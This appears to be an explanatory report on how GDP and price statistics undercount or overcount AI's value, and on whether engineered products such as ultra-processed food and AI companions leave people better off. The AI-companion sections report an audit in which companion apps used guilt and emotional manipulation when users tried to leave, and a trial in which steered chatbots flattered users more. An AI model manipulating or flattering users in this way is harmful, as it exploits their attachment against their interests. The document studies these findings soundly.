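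The best-known estimate for the whole economy comes from the Boskin Commission, a group of economists appointed by the US Senate Finance Committee. Its 1996 report, *Toward a More Accurate Measure of the Cost of Living*, concluded that the consumer price index overstated the rise in living costs by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. New products and better quality accounted for 0.6 points, and shoppers switching to cheaper goods and shops accounted for the rest. The quality component rested partly on the commissioners' judgement. Over 25 years, an error of 1.1 points a year compounds to about 31 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since changed some of its methods, but Brent Moulton, a former US government statistician, still put the total bias at 0.85 points in 2018.

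New goods can also arrive long before official indices include them. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, cite an estimate by Jerry Hausman that leaving out mobile phones biased the US telecommunications price index upwards by about 2.3 points a year.

Economists have asked whether similar errors explain why measured productivity has grown so slowly since the mid-2000s. Korinek and McKelvey accept the usual answer, that the errors are real but too small to explain the slowdown. They argue that AI may cause larger errors because it could replace human work. Better chips and free websites only helped people do things, so the gains were limited by the human time available. This is a conjecture about the future, and they don't claim that AI has already distorted the headline figures much.

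### AI in the national accounts

*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) lists gaps in the statistics at every stage from AI's inputs to its users. The data centres that serve one country may be in several others, so it is hard to assign their investment and energy use to a single economy. Occupational codes do not identify the people who build or run AI systems. Business surveys often record whether firms use AI but not how much they spend on it, and they count AI services together with other software. About 15.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 400 million weekly users, fewer than one in 20, paid for a standard subscription. The national accounts contain no household spending for the rest.

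AI can also lower measured output while leaving people as well off or better off. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of a chatbot that judges accurately whether a patient needs treatment. Patients who would have paid for an appointment stay at home, and recorded output falls. It also falls when a family plans a holiday with a chatbot instead of paying a travel agent, because the work moves from the market into the home. Statisticians often value public services at what they cost to provide. If an office handles the same number of claims with half the staff, its measured output may fall along with its wage bill.

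If an airline sets each fare from the buyer's browsing history, price statistics have no single fare to follow from month to month. Productivity is also hard to measure when firms adopt AI, because they spend heavily on preparing data, testing systems and reorganizing work. Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that the accounts treat most of this spending as a running cost, although it is investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are preparing and too high once the benefits arrive.

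The System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, changed in 2025 partly in response to these developments. Under the new edition, countries should record AI as a separate type of software and count data as an asset, valued at the cost of producing it. Neither change adds free chatbots to household consumption.

Corrado (2025), in *Review of “Making AI Count”*, calls the separate AI category "next to useless" because companies have already built AI into older products such as Google Search and Microsoft Office. If statisticians treat Office with an AI assistant as a better version of Office rather than as a new AI product, its AI won't be visible in the separate category. Coyle and Poquiz object that data become more valuable as AI models improve, even though the data cost no more to produce. Corrado is less worried, arguing that firms use data for many purposes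 and hold data of many ages, which smooths out such changes.

Corrado also defends the older method of tracing a technology through total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. AI that cuts an industry's costs should show up there even if nobody can identify it in the accounts. She and her colleagues found that making and using software accounted for about half of the growth in US labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. That figure covers all software and software research, so AI's share could be much smaller. Errors in the price indices also carry over into total factor productivity, because statisticians calculate it from real output.

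### The value of free AI to its users

The GDP-B project (the B stands for benefits) tries to measure what people gain from new and free goods by asking how much money they would accept to give them up (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025). In its experiments on Facebook, people chose between keeping the service and receiving a stated sum to give it up for a month. Some participants then had to go through with the deal, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Counting the gains from Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

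Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the approach to generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, a 2025 article in the Wall Street Journal. They offered American adults who used it a choice between keeping access and receiving varying amounts of money to give it up for a month. On average, users valued access at $98 a month. With an estimated 82 million users, this comes to about $97 billion for 2024. The largest American providers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year.

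GDP leaves out the consumer surplus from bread and tap water too, so it would be wrong to add the $97 billion to GDP and compare the total with the ordinary figure. The change in surplus over time is more informative. The surplus was about a third of 1 per cent of American GDP in 2024, which was about $29 trillion, and most of that surplus had appeared in the two years since ChatGPT's release. On these numbers, free and cheap AI might have added about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth in a measure that counted surplus. That is more than Facebook but less than the Boskin Commission's estimate for new products and better quality.

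The estimate could be too low, because people who have reorganized their studies or hobbies around a chatbot might need more money per month to give it up permanently than for a single month, or too high, because others might find that they hardly miss it. The method also assumes that what people would accept shows what is good for them, which is open to question for any choice.

### Price per token or price per task

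Developers usually charge businesses for AI by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Tokens are a convenient unit of output, but customers don't want them for their own sake. Suppose that spending on AI doubles while the price per token falls fiftyfold, and that each task now uses 50 times as many tokens, perhaps because the system writes out long chains of reasoning. The price per completed task has not changed. For the same spending, real output rises 100-fold if measured in tokens but only doubles if measured in tasks.

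Published estimates of the fall in price differ almost as widely as this example:

- Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch is a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Its detailed series, as Zhu reports it, shows falls of between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level of performance.
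- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it costs to run tests of AI ability. The price of a given score falls five- to tenfold a year.
- Korinek and McKelvey followed the cheapest model in each band of ability and found that the price per token fell 35-fold a year. Answers also got about 2.2 times longer each year, so they reduced the figure to 16-fold.
- Zhu followed the posted prices of models across the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026. With ability held constant, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year. Matched models showed a fall of only 7 per cent.

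The table applies each rate to one year in which spending grows by 145 per cent, Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for spending on AI computing in the United States in 2024. It also includes Epoch AI's estimate that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. The rates cover different periods, so the last column shows only how much the choice of price matters.

| Price measured | Source | Annual fall in price | Growth in real output |
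|---|---|---|---|
| Token, matched models | Zhu | 7% | 2.6-fold |
| Token, constant ability, whole market | Zhu | 40% | 4-fold |
| Given test score | Gundlach and colleagues | 80–90% | 12- to 25-fold |
| Task at a given level of performance | Epoch AI | 92% | 32-fold |
| Token, cheapest model, adjusted for longer answers | Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 39-fold |
| Token, cheapest model, unadjusted | Korinek and McKelvey | 97% | 86-fold |

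The estimates differ partly because they follow different buyers. Prices fall fastest for a customer who always switches to the cheapest model of adequate quality. Zhu's index covers every model in the sample, including those that few people may buy. The index also fell less steadily than its annual rate suggests. Half of the decline came in two months, when new models appeared, and the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

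The matched-model figure is so low for the same reason Nordhaus found with light. A developer releases a more capable model at about the price of the old one and seldom changes the price of either. Statisticians who follow each model separately therefore see stable prices, even though customers get more for their money by switching to the new one.

The trend in the price of a completed task is less certain. Zhu built an index by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. One version of the index more than doubled over a year, another rose by about a third, and another fell by about 38 per cent. These versions cover different months, and each one's margin of error includes zero change. The token counts also came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. He has withdrawn the per-task result that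 appeared in the first version of his paper, and it is not established whether the price per task rose or fell. Zhu's data cannot test Epoch's estimate, because they include only 14 of the 87 models on which Epoch's work on the cost of tasks relies.

The price trend also depends on which tasks are compared. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks, and that the same work has not become more expensive relative to human labour. If so, the newest work is a new good with no earlier AI price, though it often has an earlier human price. Redwood estimates that leading models cost about 3 per cent as much as people on tasks of a length at which the models succeed half the time. A statistician who used the human wage as last year's price would record a 97 per cent fall in price, before allowing for failed attempts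 and the time people spend checking the work.

### Test scores and economic value

All the estimates that adjust for ability depend on test scores, which may not reflect what customers gain. Zhu found signs that six of the tests he used had become easier for newer models, possibly because the questions had leaked into their training data. Dropping these tests barely changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the index it cut the annual decline from 59 to 32 per cent. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking does not show. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that none of the six models it tried on its own staff's work, including the two that lead its index of capabilities, met its standard for an employee.

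Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that American AI production, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 per cent in each of 2024 and 2025. Much of this output goes to other firms as an input, and national accountants subtract such inputs from GDP to avoid counting them twice. If they recorded a lower price for AI, the real output of AI firms would rise, but so would the real inputs of their customers. Total GDP would change only to the extent that AI went directly to consumers, investment or exports. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if every improvement in AI quality had carried through to final goods. They call this an upper bound. The true figure is probably well below it, because a model that scores twice as well on a test seldom makes its user's product twice as good.

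### Costs that the accounts leave out

The gaps described so far mostly make AI's contribution look too small. Others make it look too large, because the accounts omit harms as well as benefits. GDP includes the electricity that data centres buy but not the damage from their emissions or the strain on local water supplies. Coyle and Poquiz add algorithmic discrimination. Brookings mentions loss of privacy and the erosion of intellectual property, as when a company trains a model on an illustrator's work without paying her and the model then competes with her.

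In computer security, a cost can count as output. Brookings cites research in which companies with serious unrepaired weaknesses in their networks returned about 0.33 per cent less to shareholders each month than more secure companies. The research does not isolate the effect of AI, but AI can make attacks cheaper and give attackers more systems to target. If companies respond by buying new security software, the accounts record an investment and GDP rises, even if the companies are no safer than before.

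Brookings proposes a satellite account, a set of figures published alongside GDP, that would subtract such costs from AI's uncounted benefits. That total does not exist yet. The $97 billion estimate covers only the money users would want in exchange for giving up AI and leaves out the costs of their use to other people.

### Errors that better data could repair

Some of these errors are failures of record-keeping. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes one. Suppose the American chip designer Nvidia pays a factory in Taiwan $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre buys the finished server for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value in the United States, but GDP omits it. Statisticians count the $50,000 as investment, subtract it as an import, and record no export for Nvidia's share because the chip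 was abroad when Nvidia sold it. Epoch estimates that this omission lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the previous year.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed the gap to Epoch. International guidelines already describe how to close it, and the obstacles are missing data and political objections to counting goods made abroad as American exports. Better surveys could also measure what firms spend on AI, and time-use surveys could measure how many hours households save. AI providers could report each month how many tokens a standard task uses, which Zhu says is needed to calculate a price per task.

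Brookings proposes an index of AI use that would convert providers' records into a common measure based on tokens. The index would quickly show where AI was spreading, but it could not measure output, because it would also rise whenever systems used more tokens to do the same work.

Surveys can estimate what free services are worth to users, but they don't provide the kind of evidence that a sale does. Repeating the GDP-B experiments every year, with real money at stake, would show whether consumer surplus was growing. The experiments could not show what people would have paid for a service before they knew what it was.

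Other errors would remain even if statisticians saw every transaction. AI can write a different story, lesson or legal draft for each person, so there may be no identical item to compare the next month. If a client gets ten drafts of a contract instead of one, statisticians cannot tell from the records whether output has risen tenfold or not at all. Someone has to judge how much the extra drafts help. Better data also would not fix the errors in chain-weighting when preferences are not homothetic, meaning that people divide their spending differently as they get richer, even if prices stay the same.

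## What happens when products are engineered past what human appetites evolved for?

Products designed to appeal to human appetites can make people consume more without enjoying it more or living better. A purchase still raises GDP, and an hour of use still raises engagement, whatever drew the person to it. The clearest human evidence comes from trials of ultra-processed food. Trials of AI companions, chatbots built for friendship or romance, hint at a similar pattern, with small and mixed effects on well-being.

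### Supernormal stimuli

In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen tested which features of natural objects birds respond to by offering them artificial ones. Some birds chose to sit on oversized, brightly coloured plaster eggs instead of their own. Herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. The rod is a supernormal stimulus, an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one does.

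The response works well in the nest. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* reports that, among yellow-legged gulls, the number of pecks is highly correlated with the rate at which parents feed their chicks. Pecking at red, high-contrast things is therefore a proxy for getting food, and so for fitness, which is roughly an animal's success in leaving descendants. But natural selection tested this proxy only on objects that chicks met in the ancestral environment. Chicks never met a red rod there, so those that would have preferred one were no less likely to survive. Selection did not test the response to rods, just as the analyst's data between 0 and 10 did not test what happens to welfare at 200.

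Exaggerating a stimulus doesn't always strengthen the response. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes an experiment in which researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows. The parents didn't bring more food, though the researchers had expected them to, and the males fed their young less often.

Fitness is also different from welfare, so a response that no longer serves fitness may do no harm. Contraception defeats the evolutionary function of sexual desire by separating sex from reproduction. Many people's lives are better for it. Conversely, jealousy may have helped our ancestors reproduce without making them happy. Showing that an engineered product is harmful therefore requires measuring its effect on health, enjoyment or whatever else welfare consists of.

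### Wanting and liking

An appetite can mislead people by making them seek something more than they enjoy it. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the motivation to get a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their theory that the chemical messenger dopamine drives wanting but not liking. On this theory, drug use makes some people's dopamine systems lastingly more sensitive, so they want the drug more and more without liking it more.

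Much of the evidence comes from rats. Researchers infer liking from facial reactions, such as licking the lips after a taste of sugar, and wanting from how hard the animals work for food. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and eat more, but does not reliably change their liking reactions. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes an experiment in which amphetamine and earlier sensitization made a cue for sugar more attractive without increasing liking for the sugar. In another experiment, wanting and liking increased together in animals short of salt.

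Wanting and liking can therefore separate when a drug acts directly on dopamine. It is less certain that a snack or an app could separate them, because these reach the brain through the ordinary senses. Robinson and Berridge discuss sensitization in behavioural addictions as a possibility. If it happens, sales and hours of use would not reveal it, because someone who seeks a product more while liking it less looks the same in those figures as someone who has come to love it.

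### Ultra-processed food

Ultra-processed foods are industrial products, such as packaged snacks and ready meals, made largely with ingredients or methods that home cooks don't use. Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health ran the best-known trial of them in 2019. Ten men and ten women lived in a research hospital for 28 days, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. This let the researchers compare the two diets in the same person. The diets as served had the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and sodium. According to *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, participants were served twice their estimated energy needs and ate as much as they wanted.

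*Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that participants ate about 508 kilocalories a day more on an ultra-processed diet than on the comparison diet. On average they gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet, including 0.4 kg of fat, and lost 0.9 kg on the other. Yet they rated the two diets as equally pleasant, according to *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, so anyone who took their higher consumption as a sign of benefit would be misled.

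Researchers still dispute why people ate more. The equal ratings count against the explanation that ultra-processed food is a supernormal stimulus for taste. Participants also found the two diets equally filling. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* points to energy density (calories per gram) and how fast people eat. Hall's trial matched the diets on energy density with drinks included, so the solid food could still have differed. If people ate more only because they swallowed more calories before they felt full, the trial would not be evidence that they wanted the food more, either.

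It is also unclear which diet caused the difference. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* reanalyses the same data and emphasises the effect of unprocessed food. Participants' weight had been stable before the trial, then rose on the ultra-processed diet by as much as it fell on the unprocessed one. Both diets may have changed how much participants ate, although short-term shifts in body water make weight an imprecise guide to food intake. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* also urges caution in extrapolating from such a short trial to body weight over many years.

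In a longer trial, participants lost weight on average on both minimally processed and ultra-processed diets. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, studied adults with overweight or obesity in their everyday lives. Participants followed each diet for eight weeks, and both diets met the British government's guidelines for healthy eating. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that the 55 participants lost an average of 2 per cent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1 per cent on ultra-processed food.

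People lost weight on both diets, but more on the minimally processed one. They also lost more fat on that diet, according to *Ultra-processed food exposure and health outcomes*, but it was not broadly better for the heart and metabolism. Triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, fell more on the minimally processed diet, but LDL cholesterol fell less.

Whether processed food makes people gain weight therefore depends partly on what it contains. But a menu that follows official guidelines probably leaves out many of the products that firms have engineered most heavily for sales, so the trial is better evidence about what ultra-processed food could be than about what firms tend to make when they pursue profit.

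### AI companions as exaggerated friends

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that AI companions provoke unusually strong attachment because they combine features that people rarely find together. A pet is available and doesn't judge but can't discuss a bad day, and a friend who can discuss it may be asleep or disagree. A companion app replies at any hour, appears to understand and usually approves. De Freitas cites a survey in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to it than to anyone in their lives except a family member. These users had chosen the app, so the survey doesn't show how most people would respond.

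Many companies earn more when people stay longer, so they have a reason to strengthen this attachment. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all five used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. Some made users feel guilty for neglecting their companions. These tactics increased engagement in a sample of the general population. De Freitas hypothesizes that they exploit the urge to care for someone in distress as well as the need for comfort, but researchers still have to test this.

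### A trial with five doses

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested directly whether wanting and liking separate. They varied how strongly Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, sought a relationship with its users. To do this they added a steering vector, a learned list of numbers, to the model's internal activations:

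h′ = h + λv,

where h is the original activations at one layer of the model, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The doses were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Positive doses made the model warmer and more likely to claim feelings or personal experiences, and negative doses made it colder and more formal. Higher doses also made it flatter users more, so the trial cannot fully separate friendliness from flattery.

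The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to doses. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half government policy.

People liked the relationship-seeking versions more, but this preference faded. On a 100-point scale, they rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session and 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. The gap narrowed because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell over the month while ratings of the others rose. Developers often train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations, and here those reactions would have greatly overstated the lasting appeal of warmth.

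Attachment, by contrast, grew. Participants' sadness when each week's conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster at higher doses. By the end, people who had used relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, they came to feel less understood by the model.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting diverged. This is partly right, but their main measure of wanting was sadness at parting, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People can be sad to say goodbye without craving more. The intention to seek companionship is closer to wanting, though people may not act on their intentions.

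The researchers also sorted participants by whether their own liking and sadness rose or fell during the month:

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23 per cent whose sadness rose as their liking fell may be at risk of dependence, but the group is smaller than chance would predict. Liking fell for about 41 per cent of participants and sadness rose for about 68 per cent, so about 28 per cent would have shown both changes if the two trends had been unrelated. Liking and sadness therefore moved in the same direction more often than expected by chance.

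The comparison between doses is better evidence of an effect. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person developed the combination of rising sadness and falling liking. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed personal topics with a relationship-seeking version, compared with those who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

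Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a model at a dose of about 0.28, so developers who sought engagement would have had reason to make their models somewhat warmer, but not as warm as possible.

The trial did not test generated images and video, which raise a related concern. A film studio can compare a few versions of a scene before release, but a company with a video generator could make thousands, show each to a few viewers and keep whatever held their attention. Crude exaggeration might put people off, as the highest dose did. But software could search for the version that appealed most to each viewer, which might be far from what appeals most to people on average.

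### Chatbots, loneliness and well-being

The month of conversations with relationship-seeking AI brought no detectable benefit. Compared with colder versions, it barely changed emotional health (less than 0.05 standard deviations either way) and had no clear effect on loneliness or social connection. People who discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Participants used the AI for only a few minutes a day, whereas committed users of companion apps may spend hours.

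In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness could have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

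Fang and colleagues also found that an engaging design need not leave users worse off. People with the engaging voice talked for about 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot. This comparison is weaker than a purely randomized one because the voice affected how long people talked.

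*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games without AI for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. The Replika group reported more desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

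*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, a design taken from earlier social-media experiments. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw people in person more often. Emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial ended.

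The effect is small. About 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group, but adjusting for the uneven dropout gave similar estimates. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result provides little evidence about artificial friendship. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. A product may therefore reduce human contact just by being convenient, even if it isn't a supernormal stimulus.

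Evidence about committed users of companion apps is less reliable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the app Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and the study did not assign anyone to use or avoid the app, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to it for comfort.

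Other trials have found benefits. De Freitas cites experiments, including his own, in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a stranger and better than watching YouTube. The relief returned with each session over a week but did not build up. In another trial, six weeks with a wellness companion improved students' well-being relative to that of students without one. But in a further study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly.

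### Harmless pleasures and adaptation

Many engineered pleasures do little or no harm. Recorded music, spiced food and novels are more intense or more varied than anything in the environment humans evolved in, and few people would be better off without them. An AI companion that someone enjoys for ten minutes before bed might be similarly harmless, unlike one that gradually replaces the user's friends.

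People also adapt. In Kirk's trial, participants gradually grew less enthusiastic about relationship-seeking AI and came to like the colder versions more, without any rule or warning. This could reward companies for making less clingy products, provided they judge a design by how users feel after months rather than by engagement in the first week. Governments can act too. Taxes, advertising bans and health warnings helped reduce smoking in many rich countries, though only after decades of widespread harm.

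Rules can limit manipulation without banning attachment to AI. De Freitas proposes that designers keep the features that comfort people, such as constant availability and sympathetic replies, but remove the guilt appeals and simulated distress used when people try to leave. Regulators could check for those tactics without first settling whether AI companions improve or damage people's lives on average.

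## Do choices still show what is good for people when AI shapes the options?

Choices are a weaker guide to what is good for people when sellers design the options around their customers' weaknesses, and AI makes such design cheaper and more precise. Experiments have already found students who use TikTok every month but would pay to have it taken away from everyone on their campus, including themselves. But the same experiments suggest that choices still carry a good deal of information about what is good for people, and every proposed substitute depends on somebody's judgement.

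### From "chosen" to "better"

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour based only on what people buy, with no assumptions about what goes on in their minds. If a woman buys apples when she could have afforded pears instead, she reveals that she prefers apples. Samuelson required only that she be consistent, which means not buying the pears on another day when she could have afforded the apples.

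Revealed preference theory does not imply that what people choose is better for them than the alternatives. Someone who buys cigarettes every morning is choosing consistently, even if smoking harms them. But economists often assume that what people choose is better for them, and much of economic measurement relies on that assumption. Consumer surplus counts what people would pay for a good as its benefit to them. Even chain-weighted GDP matches welfare only if shoppers' spending reflects what each good is worth to them.

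The step from "chosen" to "better" needs at least four conditions:

- Information: the buyer knows what the product does, including its effects years later.
- Stable preferences: what she wants does not depend on who spoke to her last or how the shop arranged its shelves.
- Self-control: she acts on what she wants on reflection, even when something tempting is in front of her.
- Fair options: nobody has designed the options to profit from gaps in her information, preferences or self-control.

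People often fall short of the first three conditions without much harm, because many of their mistakes are scattered and partly cancel out. But when sellers optimise designs for sales, they keep whatever sells, including designs that sell because buyers make a mistake. The remaining mistakes then tend to favour the seller instead of cancelling out.

### Discarding suspect choices

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep choice as the basis of welfare economics while admitting that people choose inconsistently. They separated the options from the conditions in which someone chooses, such as the time of day or the order of a menu. Under their rule, option A is better for a person than option B if she never picks B when A is available, in any condition that the analyst accepts as evidence. If she picks salad over chips when she orders in the morning but chips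 over salad when she orders at the table, the rule does not rank the two.

When a person's choices conflict, an analyst can still rank the options by discarding some of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel wanted analysts to justify this with evidence about how the person chose, such as evidence that she misread the menu, and not with their own opinion of what she chose. This is easy to apply to a misread menu but much harder to apply to hunger. If she decides against chips in the morning but chooses them when she is hungry, one analyst might discard the later choice as a lapse, while another might discard the earlier one because she misjudged her appetite.

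The method works best when few choices are suspect. If AI came to arrange most of the pages on which people shop, watch and read, an analyst who kept all the choices made there would find many conflicts and could rank few options. Discarding those choices would leave few others, perhaps only those from experiments or from years when the options were different. Tailoring would also make lapses harder to detect, because analysts usually find them by comparing choices between the same options in different settings, and a person who always sees options made for her gives them no such choices to compare.

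### A well-meaning platform that harms its users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose owners want users to be well off but can observe only engagement, meaning how many items people watch. The owners assume, as most platforms do, that people who stay longer are happier.

Each user in the model has a reflective side and an impulsive side. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. The impulsive side continues automatically with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. Let v be the average value of an item and w the value of what the user could have done with the time. A visit then has an expected length of

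T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items, and its expected benefit to the user is

U = (v − w)/(1 − q) − pw/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches only because she can't stop. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 3, w = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
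| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement triples as moreishness rises, and it peaks at the point where the user gains nothing from visiting. Beyond that point, she foresees that a visit would leave her worse off and stops coming altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". The platform's owners see only that engagement rises steadily and then suddenly collapses.

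Longer visits can also mean happier users. If q rises to 8/9 with no moreishness, people watch 9 items because they want to, and their benefit is 18. At a moreishness of 0.8, they also watch 9 items, but their benefit is only 6. The platform can't determine which of these has happened from the average length of a visit.

Tempting content is often more enjoyable too, so engagement can be a good proxy for the user's benefit when moreishness is low and a bad one when it is high, which is extremal Goodhart within a single product. Suppose each item's value is 3 + 0.8p, where p is moreishness. The user's benefit then rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to 0 by about 0.93, when visits last nearly 19 items. A platform that surveyed its users only at low levels of moreishness would find that longer visits went with greater benefit.

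The model treats the reflective side's view as the user's true welfare, which not everyone would accept. It also assumes that users predict their own behaviour accurately on average, so engagement-seeking can eliminate their entire benefit but cannot leave them worse off than staying away would.

### Habit and self-control

People seem to predict their own social media use imperfectly. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomized experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Temporary payments for using social media less had lasting effects, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Letting people limit their own future screen time also reduced use substantially, and someone with perfect self-control would not need such a limit. Participants also paid little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

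Allcott, Gentzkow and Song use these results and an economic model to estimate that digital addiction drives about a third of social media use. If so, people use social media about one and a half times as much as they would without addiction. Hours of use still partly reflect what people want, because most use does not come from addiction.

In an earlier experiment, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their subjective well-being rose and their political views became less polarized, but they also knew less about the news. On an objective-list account of welfare, this loss of knowledge counts against the gain in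 well-being.

After the experiment, these people used Facebook much less than before and put a lower money value on it. They may have learned that they didn't need Facebook, in which case their earlier valuations were mistaken. Or they may have lost a habit, in which case each valuation was accurate at the time and it is unclear which one should count. Both experiments measured ordinary products that companies had built before generative AI, so the one-third figure in particular could be quite different for a product that software had optimized much more heavily.

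### Products that people use and wish did not exist

Choices can mislead even when people are well informed and have perfect self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students said how much money they would need to give up the app on their own, how much they would need if other participating students at their university had also been asked to give it up, and how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all of them to give it up together. As in the GDP-B experiments, some answers could lead to real payments.

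| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows differ because they compare the platform with different alternatives. A student who leaves alone misses what her friends are doing, but she misses much less if her whole campus leaves too. On these figures, the average TikTok user would be $79 worse off if she alone lacked it than if nobody had it. Joining to avoid that loss is sensible, but it shows only that using TikTok is better than being left out, not that she gains from its existence.

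To check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps. Users placed a positive value on these apps even when everyone would lose them. Their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 5 per cent of respondents would prefer a world without map apps. By contrast, 57 per cent of participants would prefer a world without TikTok, and 58 per cent a world without Instagram.

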